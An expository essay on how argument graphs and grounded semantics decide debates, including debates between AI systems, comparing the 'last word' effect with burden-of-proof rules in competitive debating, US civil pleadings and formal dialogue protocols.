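# Burden of proof and unanswered arguments in the formal judging of debates

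## How a graph of attacks decides a debate

Formal argumentation is a field between logic and artificial intelligence that studies how to draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. Its basic tool is the argument graph, a set of arguments with arrows that show which argument attacks which. A fixed procedure then determines from the graph which arguments to accept and which to reject. Two people who run the procedure on the same graph get the same answer, and neither has to understand the subject of the dispute.

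This makes the method attractive for judging debates, especially those between AI systems, where a human judge may lack the time or knowledge to check every exchange. The proponent defends an opening claim, and the opponent disputes it. Each point either side makes becomes an argument in the graph, and the label the procedure gives the opening claim is the verdict.

The procedure accepts an argument that nobody has answered, which is a problem because the last argument in any debate has no answer. Courts and debating societies faced this problem long before anyone drew argument graphs, and they handle it with rules about the burden of proof. Such a rule makes one party responsible for establishing a point, and that party loses the point if it fails. Whether these rules also give sensible defaults for debates between AI systems depends first on what the procedure does when a reply is missing.

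### Arguments, attacks and grounded semantics

The standard theory comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that lists which of them attacks which. The arguments are abstract, so once somebody has drawn the attacks as arrows in a graph, the outcome depends only on those arrows and not on any argument's wording, truth or quality of evidence.

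Two definitions do most of the work:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks an argument in it.
- A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B.

For any set S of arguments, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set S with F(S) = S. In a finite graph, we can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until the set stops growing. The empty set attacks nothing, so the first application, F(∅), gives only the arguments that have no attackers. The next adds the arguments whose attackers are all attacked by something already in the set. No argument is ever removed, because a set defends everything that its subsets defend. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, run this iteration over conflicting pieces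 of retrieved evidence before a language model judges a claim.

A rule for reading verdicts off a graph goes by the name of a semantics, and the rule just described is grounded semantics. It is easier to run by hand with labels. Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, uses the labels in, out and undec, for which plain English has accepted, rejected and undecided. The procedure is then:

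1. Accept every argument that has no attacker, or whose attackers all carry the label "rejected".
2. Reject every argument that has an accepted attacker.
3. Repeat both steps until no new label appears. Whatever still has no label is undecided.

Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people, I and A, whose countries are at war. Speaker I says that their governments cannot negotiate because A's government does not recognise I's. A answers that I's government does not recognise A's either. Each argument attacks the other, so neither speaker can claim victory. Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. Nothing attacks this new argument, so the procedure accepts it. It attacks A's argument, so the procedure rejects A's argument and accepts I's first one. Dung uses the example to illustrate an old saying, "The one who has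 the last word laughs best", and says his theory aims to give a scientific account of that principle. The last speaker's influence was therefore an intended part of the theory from the start.

### The last word in a chain

A short dispute over a software update shows how strong the influence is. The proponent opens with "The software update is safe to install" (P1). The opponent replies, "It breaks the login module" (O1). The proponent answers, "The login module does not call the changed function" (P2). In version A of the debate, the opponent then says, "The call log shows that it does" (O2), and time runs out.

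Each turn attacks the one before it, so the graph is a chain in which O2 attacks P2, P2 attacks O1, and O1 attacks P1. The procedure accepts O2 because nothing attacks it. P2 is rejected because its attacker, O2, is accepted. O1 is then accepted because its only attacker has been rejected, so P1 is rejected and the opponent wins. If the debate had ended one turn earlier, before O2, every remaining argument would have the opposite label. P2 would be accepted because nothing attacked it, O1 would be rejected, and P1 would be accepted.

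The pattern holds for chains of any length. Let the turns be A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, where each Aₖ₊₁ attacks Aₖ and there are no other attacks. The opening claim A₁ is accepted if and only if n is odd.

*Proof.* Aₙ has no attacker, so it is accepted. Now go backwards. If Aₖ₊₁ is accepted, Aₖ has an accepted attacker and is rejected. If Aₖ₊₁ is rejected, then Aₖ has lost its only attacker and is accepted. The labels therefore alternate from the end of the chain to its beginning, and Aₖ is accepted exactly when n − k is even. For the opening claim, k = 1, so n − 1 must be even, which means that n is odd. ∎

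When two sides take turns and the proponent begins, the proponent takes the odd-numbered turns. So in a chain, the opening claim survives exactly when the proponent spoke last. Dung describes a four-turn exchange of this kind, in which the opening argument is defeated "if we stop at this point", and remarks that the final argument is decisive although it does not attack the opening one directly.

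It might seem that a different semantics would avoid the result. Dung defined several. Preferred semantics, for example, looks for the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their own members, and stable semantics asks for a conflict-free set that attacks everything outside it. But Dung also proved that all of them agree on any graph in which one cannot go on for ever from an argument to its attacker, to that attacker's attacker, and so on. In a finite graph this just means that the arrows never form a loop. If each turn of a debate attacks only earlier turns, the arrows all run backwards in time and no loop can arise. For debates of that kind, a switch from grounded to preferred or stable semantics changes nothing. (There are also gradual semantics, which give each argument a number in place of a label.)

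An endless chain of attacks shows why the final turn matters. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader from Utrecht University, considers an infinite series of arguments, each attacked by the next. Every argument has an attacker, so the procedure cannot start and the grounded extension is empty. One could consistently accept all the odd-numbered arguments or all the even-numbered ones, and nothing in the graph favours either choice. A finite debate avoids this only because it has a last turn, and in practice a clock may determine which turn that is.

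The procedure rests on the sensible principle of reinstatement, under which a claim returns to good standing if somebody refutes the objection to it. In Prakken's example, Tweety presumably flies because Tweety is a bird. Someone objects that Tweety is a penguin, and someone else points out that the observation of a penguin was unreliable. It seems right to go back to believing that Tweety flies. Applying this principle repeatedly to a record that simply ends produces the odd-even result. Because the arguments are abstract, the quality of the last one makes no difference. Whether O2 cites a real log or an invented one, P1 falls as long as whoever draws the graph counts O2 as an attack on P2 and nobody attacks O2 in turn.

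### One surviving attacker is enough

Real debates branch, and in a branching debate the last speaker can lose. In version B of the dispute, the opponent makes two points in the first reply: "It breaks the login module" (O1) and "It removes an encryption check" (O3). The proponent answers the login point with P2 but says nothing about encryption, and the debate ends.

P2 and O3 have no attackers, so the procedure accepts both. Because P2 attacks O1, the procedure rejects O1. But O3 attacks P1 directly, so the procedure also rejects P1. The debate had three turns, an odd number, and the proponent spoke last, but the odd-even result does not apply because the graph is no longer a chain.

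This happens because an argument is in only if all its attackers are out, and a single accepted attacker is enough to put it out. On this reading, a proponent who refutes nine objections out of ten is in the same position as one who refutes none. The procedure also takes no account of how much the surviving objection matters. Even if the encryption check was obsolete and everyone at the table knew it, O3 still defeats P1 unless somebody takes a turn to say so.

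### Arguments that attack each other

Version A is based on the assumption that the arrow between O2 and P2 runs one way, but one could also draw it in both directions. P2 is the argument that the login module does not call the changed function, and O2 is the argument that it does. Each, if correct, is a reason to reject the other.

The textbook case of mutual attack is the Nixon diamond. One argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that, because he was a Republican, he was not. Each argument attacks the other, and the graph contains nothing else. Step 1 of the procedure finds no argument without an attacker, so step 2 has nothing to apply to and both arguments stay undecided. There are two other consistent ways to label the pair, each accepting one argument and rejecting the other, but they are symmetric and the graph gives no ground for choosing between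 them. Grounded semantics leaves as much undecided as it consistently can. *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, by Caminada and Podlaszewski, offers another way to understand this caution, in which an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its defender can win a certain formal dialogue against a maximally sceptical opponent.

Undecided status can also spread along the arrows. If P2 and O2 attack each other in version A, neither gets a label. O1's only attacker, P2, is then neither accepted nor rejected, so O1 stays undecided, and so does P1 for the same reason. Prakken mentions the nickname "zombie arguments" for arguments like P2, which are not accepted but can still stop other arguments from being accepted. Preferred semantics doesn't settle the debate either. It gives two sets, one with P1 and P2 and the other with O1 and O2, so P1 is acceptable in the first and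 unacceptable in the second.

| Argument | Version A | Version A with P2 and O2 attacking each other | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: the update is safe to install | rejected | undecided | rejected |
| O1: it breaks the login module | accepted | undecided | rejected |
| P2: the login module does not call the changed function | rejected | undecided | accepted |
| O2: the call log shows that it does | accepted | undecided | absent |
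| O3: it removes an encryption check | absent | absent | accepted |

The update dispute thus ends in a loss for the proponent or in a draw depending on one arrowhead, and somebody has to decide whether to include it. Prakken, who uses "defeat" where Dung uses "attack", takes an arrow from one argument to another to mean that they conflict and that the first is not weaker. The arrow therefore runs one way if the call log is better evidence than the proponent's bare assertion, and both ways if it is no better. This judgement about the strength of evidence has to come from outside the graph, and the procedure takes it as given.

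### What a missing arrow means

The results in versions A and B depend on the absence of any attack on O2 or O3. Grounded semantics treats each missing arrow as a fact about the dispute. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) states the assumption that, in an ordinary framework, the presence or absence of an arrow shows with certainty whether an attack exists.

This is reasonable for Dung's purpose. He wanted a common account of several logics of default reasoning, in which one draws a plausible conclusion as long as no information counts against it. He compares default reasoning to "arguing with Nature", and his definitions refer throughout to an "arbitrary but fixed" framework. If the framework contains every argument that follows from a given body of information, then an argument has no attacker only when that information really contains nothing against it,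 and time limits play no part.

A problem arises when the transcript of a debate is used as that fixed body of arguments, because an argument in a transcript can lack an attacker for at least three different reasons. There may be no good reply to it. The other side may have had a turn to reply but used it for something else, in which case the argument is a dropped argument. Or the other side may have had no turn left, which makes it a cut-off argument. In the update dispute, O3 is dropped and O2 is cut off, but the graph shows both simply as unanswered, and each defeats P1.

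Prakken notes that the framework applies equally well when people have constructed only some of the arguments they could have. That is mathematically correct, but a partial record changes what the result means. For version A, the sound conclusion is only that P1 fails relative to the four arguments presented. A judge who reports that the proponent lost the debate leaves out that qualification, and a user who decides not to install the update because of that report is relying on something the procedure did not establish.

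Missing arrows can also come from the way people build the graph. In the system of Han and colleagues, when two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the arrow runs from the more credible one to the less credible one, and a tie produces no arrow. Two tied items with no other attacker therefore both end up in the grounded extension, whereas a two-way arrow would have left both undecided. The final language model also receives all the evidence and the credibility scores, which may well limit the damage, but the labels alone mark both items as accepted even though the contradiction is unresolved.

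In its standard form, the label "undecided" cannot mark the places where a reply might be missing. Baroni, Giacomin and Liao, in *I don’t care, I don’t know . . . I know too much!*, point out that the usual semantics give every argument a status and allow only one kind of indecision. In grounded semantics that indecision comes from loops such as the Nixon diamond, and an unanswered argument is never part of a loop. Baroni and colleagues discuss an alternative scheme with a fourth label for arguments on which the judge abstains. Its rules permit abstention on an argument that would otherwise be accepted, so a judge could abstain on the cut-off argument O2. But the judge must then also abstain on P2, and in turn on O1 and P1, which leaves no verdict on any argument in the chain.

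A more developed response is to represent the uncertainty in the graph. *On Incompleteness in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly, 2022) surveys incomplete argumentation frameworks, which sort arguments and attacks into certain and uncertain ones. An argument might be uncertain because one does not know whether the other party is aware of it or would choose to use it. Such frameworks may also arise while someone is still collecting the arguments (Baumeister, Neugebauer and colleagues, *Verification in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*). A debate that ran out of time fits this description. Each way of settling the uncertain elements gives an ordinary graph, called a completion. An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them.

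Suppose that in version A the proponent, given one more turn, might have said that the call log came from an older build. We can call this P3 and enter it as an uncertain argument that attacks O2. The graph then has two completions. Without P3, the labels are those of version A and P1 is rejected. With P3, the chain has five arguments, an odd number, so P1 is accepted. P1 is therefore possibly but not necessarily accepted, which describes the debate when time ran out much better than "rejected" does.

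Representing uncertainty explicitly can take more computation, since n uncertain elements can have up to 2ⁿ completions. Under grounded semantics, ordinary acceptance is quick to compute, but possible acceptance is NP-complete and necessary acceptance is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. This may not matter much in practice, since Mailly reports that methods based on general-purpose logic solvers scale well in experiments, and a debate transcript is small. A more serious problem is that someone has to think of P3. If a reply only has to be possible, one can add a possible attacker to every unanswered argument, and P1 is then possibly but not necessarily accepted in version A, version B, and the three-turn debate that the proponent won. The formalism can represent the matter as open, but it does not supply a default verdict, meaning a result for cases that the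 arguments leave unsettled.

A burden of proof supplies one. In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, Prakken and Sartor study the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses an issue still in doubt at the end (lawyers distinguish it from a burden of production and a tactical burden). They stress that one checks it only once the proceedings are over and the parties have provided all their evidence, so the check is purely a matter of inference. A court completes its record by closing it, and this is justified because both sides have had their chance. Version B more or less meets that condition, since the proponent had a turn to answer O3, but Version A does not, because the record closed on a new argument.

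The legal idea is also hard to carry over to graphs because a burden of persuasion applies only to issues still in doubt. The version of the dispute in which P2 and O2 attack each other has such an issue. If the proponent must establish that the update is safe, the proponent loses, and if the opponent must establish that it breaks the login module, P1 stands. In versions A and B as first drawn, nothing is in doubt, because grounded semantics has already accepted O2 and O3 and rejected P1. A burden of proof would make a difference there only if it applied earlier, to the question of whether an unanswered argument should count as accepted.

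## Dropped arguments in competitive debating and in court pleadings

In American policy debate, a school and college contest in which two teams of two argue over a proposed policy, an argument counts as conceded if the other side could have answered it but did not. Grounded semantics also accepts these dropped arguments.

Judges apply the convention with the help of written notes, which debaters call the flow. A judge typically gives each speech its own column and writes each reply beside the argument it answers, so a dropped argument shows up as a row with a gap in it. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, asks them to treat a dropped argument as valid even if they personally disagree with it, because it is the opposing team's job to point out errors. A judge who supplies the missing reply has in effect joined one of the teams. Debaters call this intervention,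 and many regard it as the worst thing a judge can do. (Some experimenters give language-model judges a similar instruction to note dropped arguments.)

The convention on dropped arguments is a custom among judges. None of the six rules for policy debate in the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) concerns dropped arguments. The rules do set the order and length of the speeches, which greatly affect what a team can leave unanswered.

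### Why speed pays

If silence counts as concession, a team gains by making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer. Garner's *Argument Talk*, a column of advice for litigators, describes this strategy, called "spreading", in which debaters make quick points at "motor-mouth speed" and hope that some go unanswered.

The policy-debate timetable makes it harder for the affirmative team to answer every argument. The negative team, which opposes the policy, gives an eight-minute speech and then, after a short cross-examination, a five-minute rebuttal. The affirmative then has five minutes to answer all thirteen minutes of argument. If the negative spent fifteen seconds on each point, it could make 52, and the affirmative would have less than six seconds for each reply. The affirmative can answer everything only if its replies take, on average, at most 5/13 (about 38%) of the time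 the original points took. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since the negative uses part of its time to repeat earlier points and a skilled opponent can answer several weak points at once if they share a flaw. The same arithmetic would apply to AI debaters under a word limit.

A team can also gain an advantage by dividing one argument into parts. Ethos Debate, a coaching website, gives the example of a topicality argument, the claim that the affirmative's plan falls outside the set topic. The argument contains a definition of a word in the topic, an explanation of how the plan fails to fit that definition, and reasons to prefer it. Affirmative teams often offer a rival definition but don't address the reasons. The coach thinks they have already lost at that point, because they can't answer the reasons later. The coach recalls winning on topicality once or twice a tournament,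 partly for this reason. Turning a debate into an argument graph raises a similar problem, because the number of separate arguments affects how many can go unanswered.

### New arguments in the last speech

The affirmative speaks last in policy debate. If it could save its best point for that speech, the negative would be treated as conceding a point it never had a turn to answer, and the convention would be hard to defend. Many judges therefore disregard new arguments in the final speeches.

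As Ethos Debate states the rule, a team gets one chance to respond to an argument. If it could have answered but did not, it has accepted the argument and cannot return to it in a later rebuttal. Otherwise the affirmative could answer every objection in the last speech, when the negative can no longer reply. The affirmative's first rebuttal may still contain entirely new replies to arguments from the negative speeches just before it, because that is the affirmative's first chance to answer them.

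Together the two rules separate dropped arguments from cut-off arguments, but the second rule depends heavily on the judge. Bryce Piotrowski, a coach in the American format Public Forum, writes in the National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable* that nearly all judges in that format refuse new arguments in the second team's summary speech. NCFCA, a Christian league in the United States, deliberately has no such rule and explains why in *New Arguments in Rebuttals*. The league accepts that late arguments sometimes win a round unfairly, but it leaves the matter to judges and asks debaters not to accuse an opponent of breaking a rule.

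### Formats in which silence means less

A dropped argument counts less reliably outside the American formats. According to Vancouver Debate's glossary entry *Concede (or “Concession”)*, Public Forum judges generally take a concession as agreement, although the debater must still explain why it matters to the result. World Schools and British Parliamentary judges do not always do so, and a team must explain the argument's importance and return to it in later speeches.

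British Parliamentary debates have four teams, two on each side, and judges rank all four. In WUDC (2023), an older edition of the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship, the organisers tell judges to credit any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory unless another team rebuts it. An argument that everyone ignores remains "as true in the context of the debate" as when its speaker presented it, so a weak argument stays weak even if nobody answers it. The judge then weighs the unanswered argument against the other teams' arguments, some of which may also have gone unanswered. A team may reasonably ignore an implausible side remark, but it has to rebut an implausible claim if its opponents' whole case rests on it.

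The manual also covers cases where a team had no chance to reply. This can happen when the last opposition speaker, who may not add new arguments, explains an old one in a new way, or when a later team refuses every interruption an earlier team attempts. Judges must then estimate an argument's "robustness", meaning how well it would have stood up if the other side had been able to engage with it. Where they can, they should base the estimate on material already in the debate. The organisers call this a last resort, because it requires judges to do some of the debaters' reasoning for them. WUDC has since amended the manual, most recently for the 2026 championship in Sofia.

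World Schools judges have similar discretion. The official briefing from the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) asks them to decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would and to make assessments that are "holistic and comparative". Content and style each make up 40% of the criteria, and strategy makes up 20%. Another WSDC briefing warns judges not to construct ideas that debaters have not explained well. A judge can therefore give an unanswered argument little weight, but shouldn't supply explanation that the debater left out.

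### A condition on concession

Some critics of the American convention would keep it but count an uncontested argument as conceded only if it passes a prima facie test, meaning that it would be adequate if it were true and unopposed. Without this condition, they argue, the convention favours quantity and has judges look for gaps in their notes instead of weighing arguments. The condition fits traditional debate theory. Jacobs, in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, lists making a prima facie case among six obligations of reasonable argumentation.

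In Piotrowski's main example, an affirmative team argues, without reading any evidence, that data centres will destroy the environment because they use so much water, and that this will cause extinction. The negative never answers the argument but is ahead on everything else. A judge who applies the convention strictly may have to vote affirmative, since extinction would outweigh any other harm in the debate.

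The usual reply is that the test brings back intervention by the judge. The teams may well have disputed whether an argument was adequate, but the judge decides this after the last speech, without hearing from either of them. Two judges may apply different standards, and a team cannot know in advance which of its unanswered points will count.

Piotrowski accepts that judges differ but argues that every judge must set some minimum for what counts as an argument. If the affirmative keeps shortening its claim, down to "Data centers → extinction!", every reasonable judge will at some point stop treating it as an argument. Even judges who try not to intervene fill gaps from their own knowledge of the topic, or from parts of the evidence that nobody read aloud. Piotrowski would therefore count an argument only if the judge can explain back to the debaters its claim, the reason for it and its importance,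 without adding any reasoning. This is probably easier to apply consistently than a general test of adequacy, because the judge looks only for missing steps. The evidence that the problem is widespread is weaker. Piotrowski offers only coaching experience and one transcript from a 2026 championship, and does not count how often dropped fragments decide debates.

Neither test checks whether the premises are true, so an argument built on an invented statistic can pass if its steps are complete and its conclusion would follow from that statistic.

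### Silence in court pleadings

Courts distinguish between a party who failed to answer and one who had no duty to. A civil case in a US federal court begins with written pleadings. The plaintiff files a complaint that contains numbered allegations, and the defendant usually has 21 days to file an answer. Rule 8(b)(6), in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, gives silence two different effects:

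- If the rules require a responsive pleading, an allegation that the party does not deny counts as admitted. Allegations about the amount of damages are an exception.
- If the rules do not require one, the allegation counts as "denied or avoided". To avoid an allegation is to bring up further facts that remove its legal effect.

The amendments of December 2025, which U.S. Courts lists, left Rule 8 unchanged.

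The second provision covers allegations made in the last pleading. Suppose a defendant sued over a debt answers that the plaintiff released the debt years ago. Under Rule 7(a), the plaintiff files a reply to an answer only if the court orders one. Without that order, the law treats the allegation of a release as denied, so the defendant gains nothing from having made it in the last pleading.

Spreading doesn't work well in pleadings either, because denying allegations takes little effort. A defendant who disputes everything in good faith can file one general denial, whether the complaint has ten allegations or three hundred. A party that lacks the knowledge to admit or deny an allegation can say so, which has the effect of a denial. Rule 11 limits abuse by requiring denials to be based on the evidence, or reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

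A defendant who files no answer risks a default judgment. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2006 that the government did not have to prove its factual allegations against a defendant named Craighead because he had failed to answer its complaint. The U.S. Court of International Trade explains that a party in default admits the facts but not conclusions of law, so a court must still ask whether the unchallenged facts make a legitimate cause of action. It cites a 1975 case in which another appeals court threw out a default judgment because the pleadings did not support it. The Fourth Circuit requires the same check in an opinion on FindLaw.

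This is close to the prima facie test, since the court takes the unanswered facts as true and asks whether they are enough to support the claim. Intervention is less of a worry here because the law already specifies what each kind of claim must contain. A debating judge has no such list and must decide what would be enough for each new topic. Federal courts also prefer to hear cases on the merits, as the Northern District of Georgia notes in one order.

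Outside the pleadings, the effect of silence depends more on context. Garner asked several advocates and one appellate judge, Harry Edwards of the District of Columbia Circuit, about it. Edwards doubted that there was a simple answer and thought much depends on who carries the burden of proof. If that party has plainly failed to meet it, the other side may say little or nothing. If one party asserts an important fact and the other is silent, the court will often call the fact "uncontested", but not necessarily "conceded". Garner adds that courts routinely refuse arguments first raised in a reply brief, much as debate judges refuse new arguments in a final speech.

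Jonathan Massey, a former national debating champion, told Garner that as a young lawyer he often pointed out arguments his opponents had dropped. It never seemed to help, and sometimes the court came up with better arguments than his opponents had made. Massey concluded that judges care about reaching the right decision because an erroneous precedent affects people outside the case. A debating tournament can accept a wrong answer to the question as long as the better team wins. When somebody will act on the verdict of an AI debate, reaching the right answer matters more than rewarding the better debater.

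### The software update under these rules

In version B of the software-update dispute, the proponent dropped O3, "It removes an encryption check". A policy-debate judge would take the removal as conceded. But O3 would fail Piotrowski's test, and probably the prima facie test, because the opponent never explained what the check did or why removing it makes the update unsafe. A court would similarly treat the removal as admitted, but the judge would still decide whether it was a sufficient objection. In the graph, O3 would stay accepted, but the arrow from O3 to P1 would need a separate justification. Without that arrow, grounded semantics would accept P1, because P2 has defeated the only other objection.

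Version A is harder. O2, the argument that the call log contains a call to the changed function, came in the last turn. The ban on new arguments does not clearly exclude it, because O2 answers a point the proponent had only just made. The rule of one chance to respond allows it, since this was the opponent's first opportunity to reply. The prima facie test does not exclude it either, because a call in the log would refute P2. A British Parliamentary judge could ask how well O2 would have survived a reply, but a judge who cannot inspect the log would mostly be guessing.

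Rule 8(b)(6) suggests treating O2 as denied. This can be modelled by adding a denial that attacks O2 and that O2 attacks in return. Both are then undecided, which leaves P2, O1 and P1 undecided too. The opponent no longer wins merely by speaking last, and a burden of persuasion can apply to the undecided issue. But the same treatment would leave every argument undecided in any chain of single replies, including the three-turn debate that the proponent won. This is workable in court because pleadings only establish what the parties dispute, and the parties can then bring evidence under rules about who must produce it and who must persuade. An AI debate that ends with its last argument has no later stage, so automatic denial would decide every chain of single replies in favour of whichever side the default verdict favours.

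## Dialogue protocols that say who must reply

A judge who reads a finished transcript may be unable to tell whether a missing reply was a concession or an accident of timing. One remedy is a dialogue protocol, a set of rules that applies during the debate. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) surveys the main examples and describes their parts, which include rules for which moves are legal at each point, whose turn it is, when the dialogue ends and who has won. Under a suitable turn rule, the record shows who was supposed to answer an unanswered argument.

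### The argument game for grounded semantics

Many protocols build on argument games, which logicians use to test whether a semantics accepts an argument. The proponent plays the argument to be tested. The players then take turns, each attacking the argument that the other has just played, and a player who cannot move loses. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, describes a version for grounded semantics that gives the two sides unequal tasks:

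- The proponent must attack the opponent's last argument with one that it does not attack back.
- The opponent needs only an argument that attacks the proponent's last one, even if the attack is mutual.

The proponent also may not repeat an argument, which prevents endless games when the stock of arguments is finite.

In the variant of the software-update dispute where P2 (the login module does not call the changed function) and O2 (the call log shows that it does) attack each other, the opponent may play O2 against P2, because casting doubt is enough. The proponent then has no legal move, since the only argument that attacks O2 is P2, and O2 attacks it back. The proponent loses, although grounded semantics leaves P1 undecided. Prakken (2008) points out in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* that the proponent loses this game whenever the evidence is balanced, and so carries the burden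 of persuasion for all its claims. (Some later games let the players switch roles from issue to issue.) Finding out whether P1 is rejected or only undecided requires a second game that opens with O1. O1's defender also loses, so P1 is undecided.

The result of a single game is weak evidence of whether grounded semantics accepts the opening argument. In a finite graph, grounded semantics accepts that argument exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that gives the proponent a reply to every attack the opponent could make and leaves the opponent without a move in every line of play. In Version B, if the opponent attacks P1 with O1, the login objection, the proponent answers with P2 and wins. If the opponent chooses O3, the removed encryption check, the proponent has no reply. The proponent can therefore win a game about P1 against a careless opponent even though grounded semantics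 rejects P1. The proponent can also lose a game about an argument that grounded semantics accepts, because a proponent with two possible replies may pick the one that the opponent can refute.

Caminada and Podlaszewski designed their discussion game so that a single game can settle whether an argument is accepted. The proponent claims that an argument is accepted, and the opponent asks why. To defend a claim that an argument is accepted, the proponent must declare all its attackers rejected. To defend a claim that an argument is rejected, the proponent must declare one of its attackers accepted. The opponent concedes a statement only when earlier concessions force it to, and the proponent may not give as a reason a statement it has already made but the opponent has not yet conceded.

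In version B, the proponent would have to declare both O1 and O3 rejected. It can defend rejecting O1 by pointing to P2, which the opponent must concede because nothing attacks it. It has no reason to offer for rejecting O3, so it loses the game despite winning the login point. In the variant with mutual attack, the proponent would need P2 to explain why O2 is rejected while the opponent is still questioning P2, and the rules forbid that circularity. The proponent needs only one win against this sceptical opponent, and the length of the game grows only in proportion to the number of arguments, whereas a winning strategy in the standard game can be exponentially large.

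But this works because both players can see the whole graph. The proponent has to answer every attacker, so somebody must already have listed them.

### When new arguments appear during the dispute

In a real dispute, the parties add information as they speak. Prakken asked in 2001 whether rules that work for a fixed set of arguments still work under those conditions, and proposed two tests. A protocol is sound if, whenever the proponent wins, a winning strategy exists for the opening argument on the basis of what the parties have said. It is fair if, once such a strategy exists, the proponent can win every continuation in which nobody adds new information. That basis may include unstated arguments that follow from the stated premises taken together.

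A protocol that allows only one reply to each move can fail the soundness test. Suppose the proponent supports P1 by saying that the update replaces a faulty function everywhere. The opponent raises the login objection, and the proponent answers that the login module keeps its own copy of the old function. The proponent's two statements together support a new objection to P1, because the fault survives in the login module. But the opponent has already used its one reply to P1, so the proponent wins even though its own statements undermine P1.

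Letting players return to earlier points in the current line of argument helps, but it isn't enough to make the protocol fair, even if one counts only arguments that somebody actually made. In one of Prakken's examples, the proponent gives up a line after the opponent refutes it with a statement *d*, then tries a new line that itself relies on *d*. The opponent uses *e* to refute *d*. This would also rescue the first line, but the proponent may no longer go back to it.

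### Relevance and the next turn

Prakken's solution is to allow a late reply to any earlier move by the other side, provided the reply is relevant. To define relevance, the protocol keeps a running status for every move. A move stands if all the attacks made on it so far have fallen, and it falls if any of them stands. This is the same backward labelling that decides a chain of arguments, applied to the moves so far. A new attack is relevant only if it changes the status of the opening move.

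Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) combines relevance with a turn rule. The proponent is the current winner if the opening move stands, and otherwise the opponent is. The turn belongs to the current loser, who keeps it until an attack reverses the opening move's status. In the later paper on adjudication, Prakken describes the tactical burden of proof in the same terms, as the need to do something to become the current winner.

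Version A of the software-update dispute then runs as follows.

| Latest move | Status of P1 | Who has the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| P1: the update is safe to install | accepted | opponent |
| O1: it breaks the login module | rejected | proponent |
| P2: the login module does not call the changed function | accepted | opponent |
| O2: the call log shows that it does | rejected | proponent |

O2 is relevant and passes the turn to the proponent. If the dialogue stops there, it has been interrupted, and O2 is a cut-off argument. If the proponent takes the turn and has nothing to say, O2 becomes a dropped argument. The graph looks the same in both cases, but a record of turns shows which one occurred.

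The same applies to the three-turn debate that the proponent won. Stopping it after P2 interrupts the opponent, who was due to speak. Under this turn rule, a time limit always interrupts the party that is losing, so the result of an interrupted debate deserves some suspicion whichever side it favours.

The relevance rule also changes version B, where the opponent raised the login and encryption objections in one turn. P1 has already fallen after the login objection, so the encryption objection changes nothing and is not yet legal. The opponent can raise it once the proponent has answered the login objection. The rule prevents spreading because only one objection is legal at a time.

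Prakken regards this restriction as a drawback where the parties cannot reply to each other immediately, as in a parliamentary debate, and also defines a weaker rule. It allows an attack that gives the speaker an additional way to win or takes one away from the other side. The opponent may then raise both objections together, and the proponent must defeat both to be winning again. The proponent keeps the turn until it has done so, which protects the proponent if turns have no length limit. With a word limit, the weaker rule would again give an advantage to a speaker who makes many quick points.

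### What the soundness and fairness results cover

Prakken proved in 2001 that the protocol with the relevance rule is sound and fair. The result applies to disputes where players make one argument per turn and never withdraw anything. A player wins when it is the other side's turn and that side has no relevant reply available from what the parties have said.

The proof of soundness works backwards from the end of a dialogue that the proponent has won. The opening move stands, so each attack on it was defeated by a reply from the proponent that also stands, and one can follow these replies until they reach moves that nobody has answered. Together they form a winning strategy, because any further attack on them would have been a legal move, and the opponent had none left. In the proof of fairness, the proponent keeps playing from a winning strategy, which must have finitely many lines. The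 opponent can cause delay by attacking weaker arguments that the proponent used earlier, but there are only finitely many of these and they become irrelevant one by one.

The 2005 protocol also lets parties ask "why?", concede and retract. Prakken proved that in a finite dialogue under this protocol, even if the parties still have moves left, the proponent is ahead exactly when an argument for the claim is accepted under grounded semantics, counting only the arguments that the parties have put forward and defended. An argument counts as defended if none of its premises faces an unanswered "why?" and nobody has retracted any part of it.

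The first condition is that nobody has conceded or retracted anything, since a party can give up a winning position by mistake. The second is that the dialogue is logically completed, meaning that the parties have made every counterargument that follows from the stated premises, wherever it applies. Prakken calls this "quite a strong condition". The relevance rule makes it even harder to meet, because some of those counterarguments may be irrelevant and therefore illegal.

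Many protocols require each party to keep its statements consistent. This rule can also prevent a proponent from winning even when the parties' statements justify its claim. In Prakken's counterexample, the proponent first supports a premise with *s*, then replaces that support with another reason. To answer a later objection, it needs an argument that uses not-*s*, but its earlier commitment to *s* makes that argument illegal, so it cannot win.

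Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems cover only what the parties have said. In version A, they do not cover the proponent's possible reply that the call log came from an older build, because that reply would add new information.

### A party that avoids its turn

A turn rule gives a party the chance to answer, but the party may use the turn for something else. Under a rule from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose work around 1970 began the modern study of these systems, a party asked "Why A?" must assert A again, withdraw its commitment to A, or give an argument for A. Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, notes that this rule is weaker than the usual burden of proof, which requires a party to support a challenged assertion and not merely repeat it.

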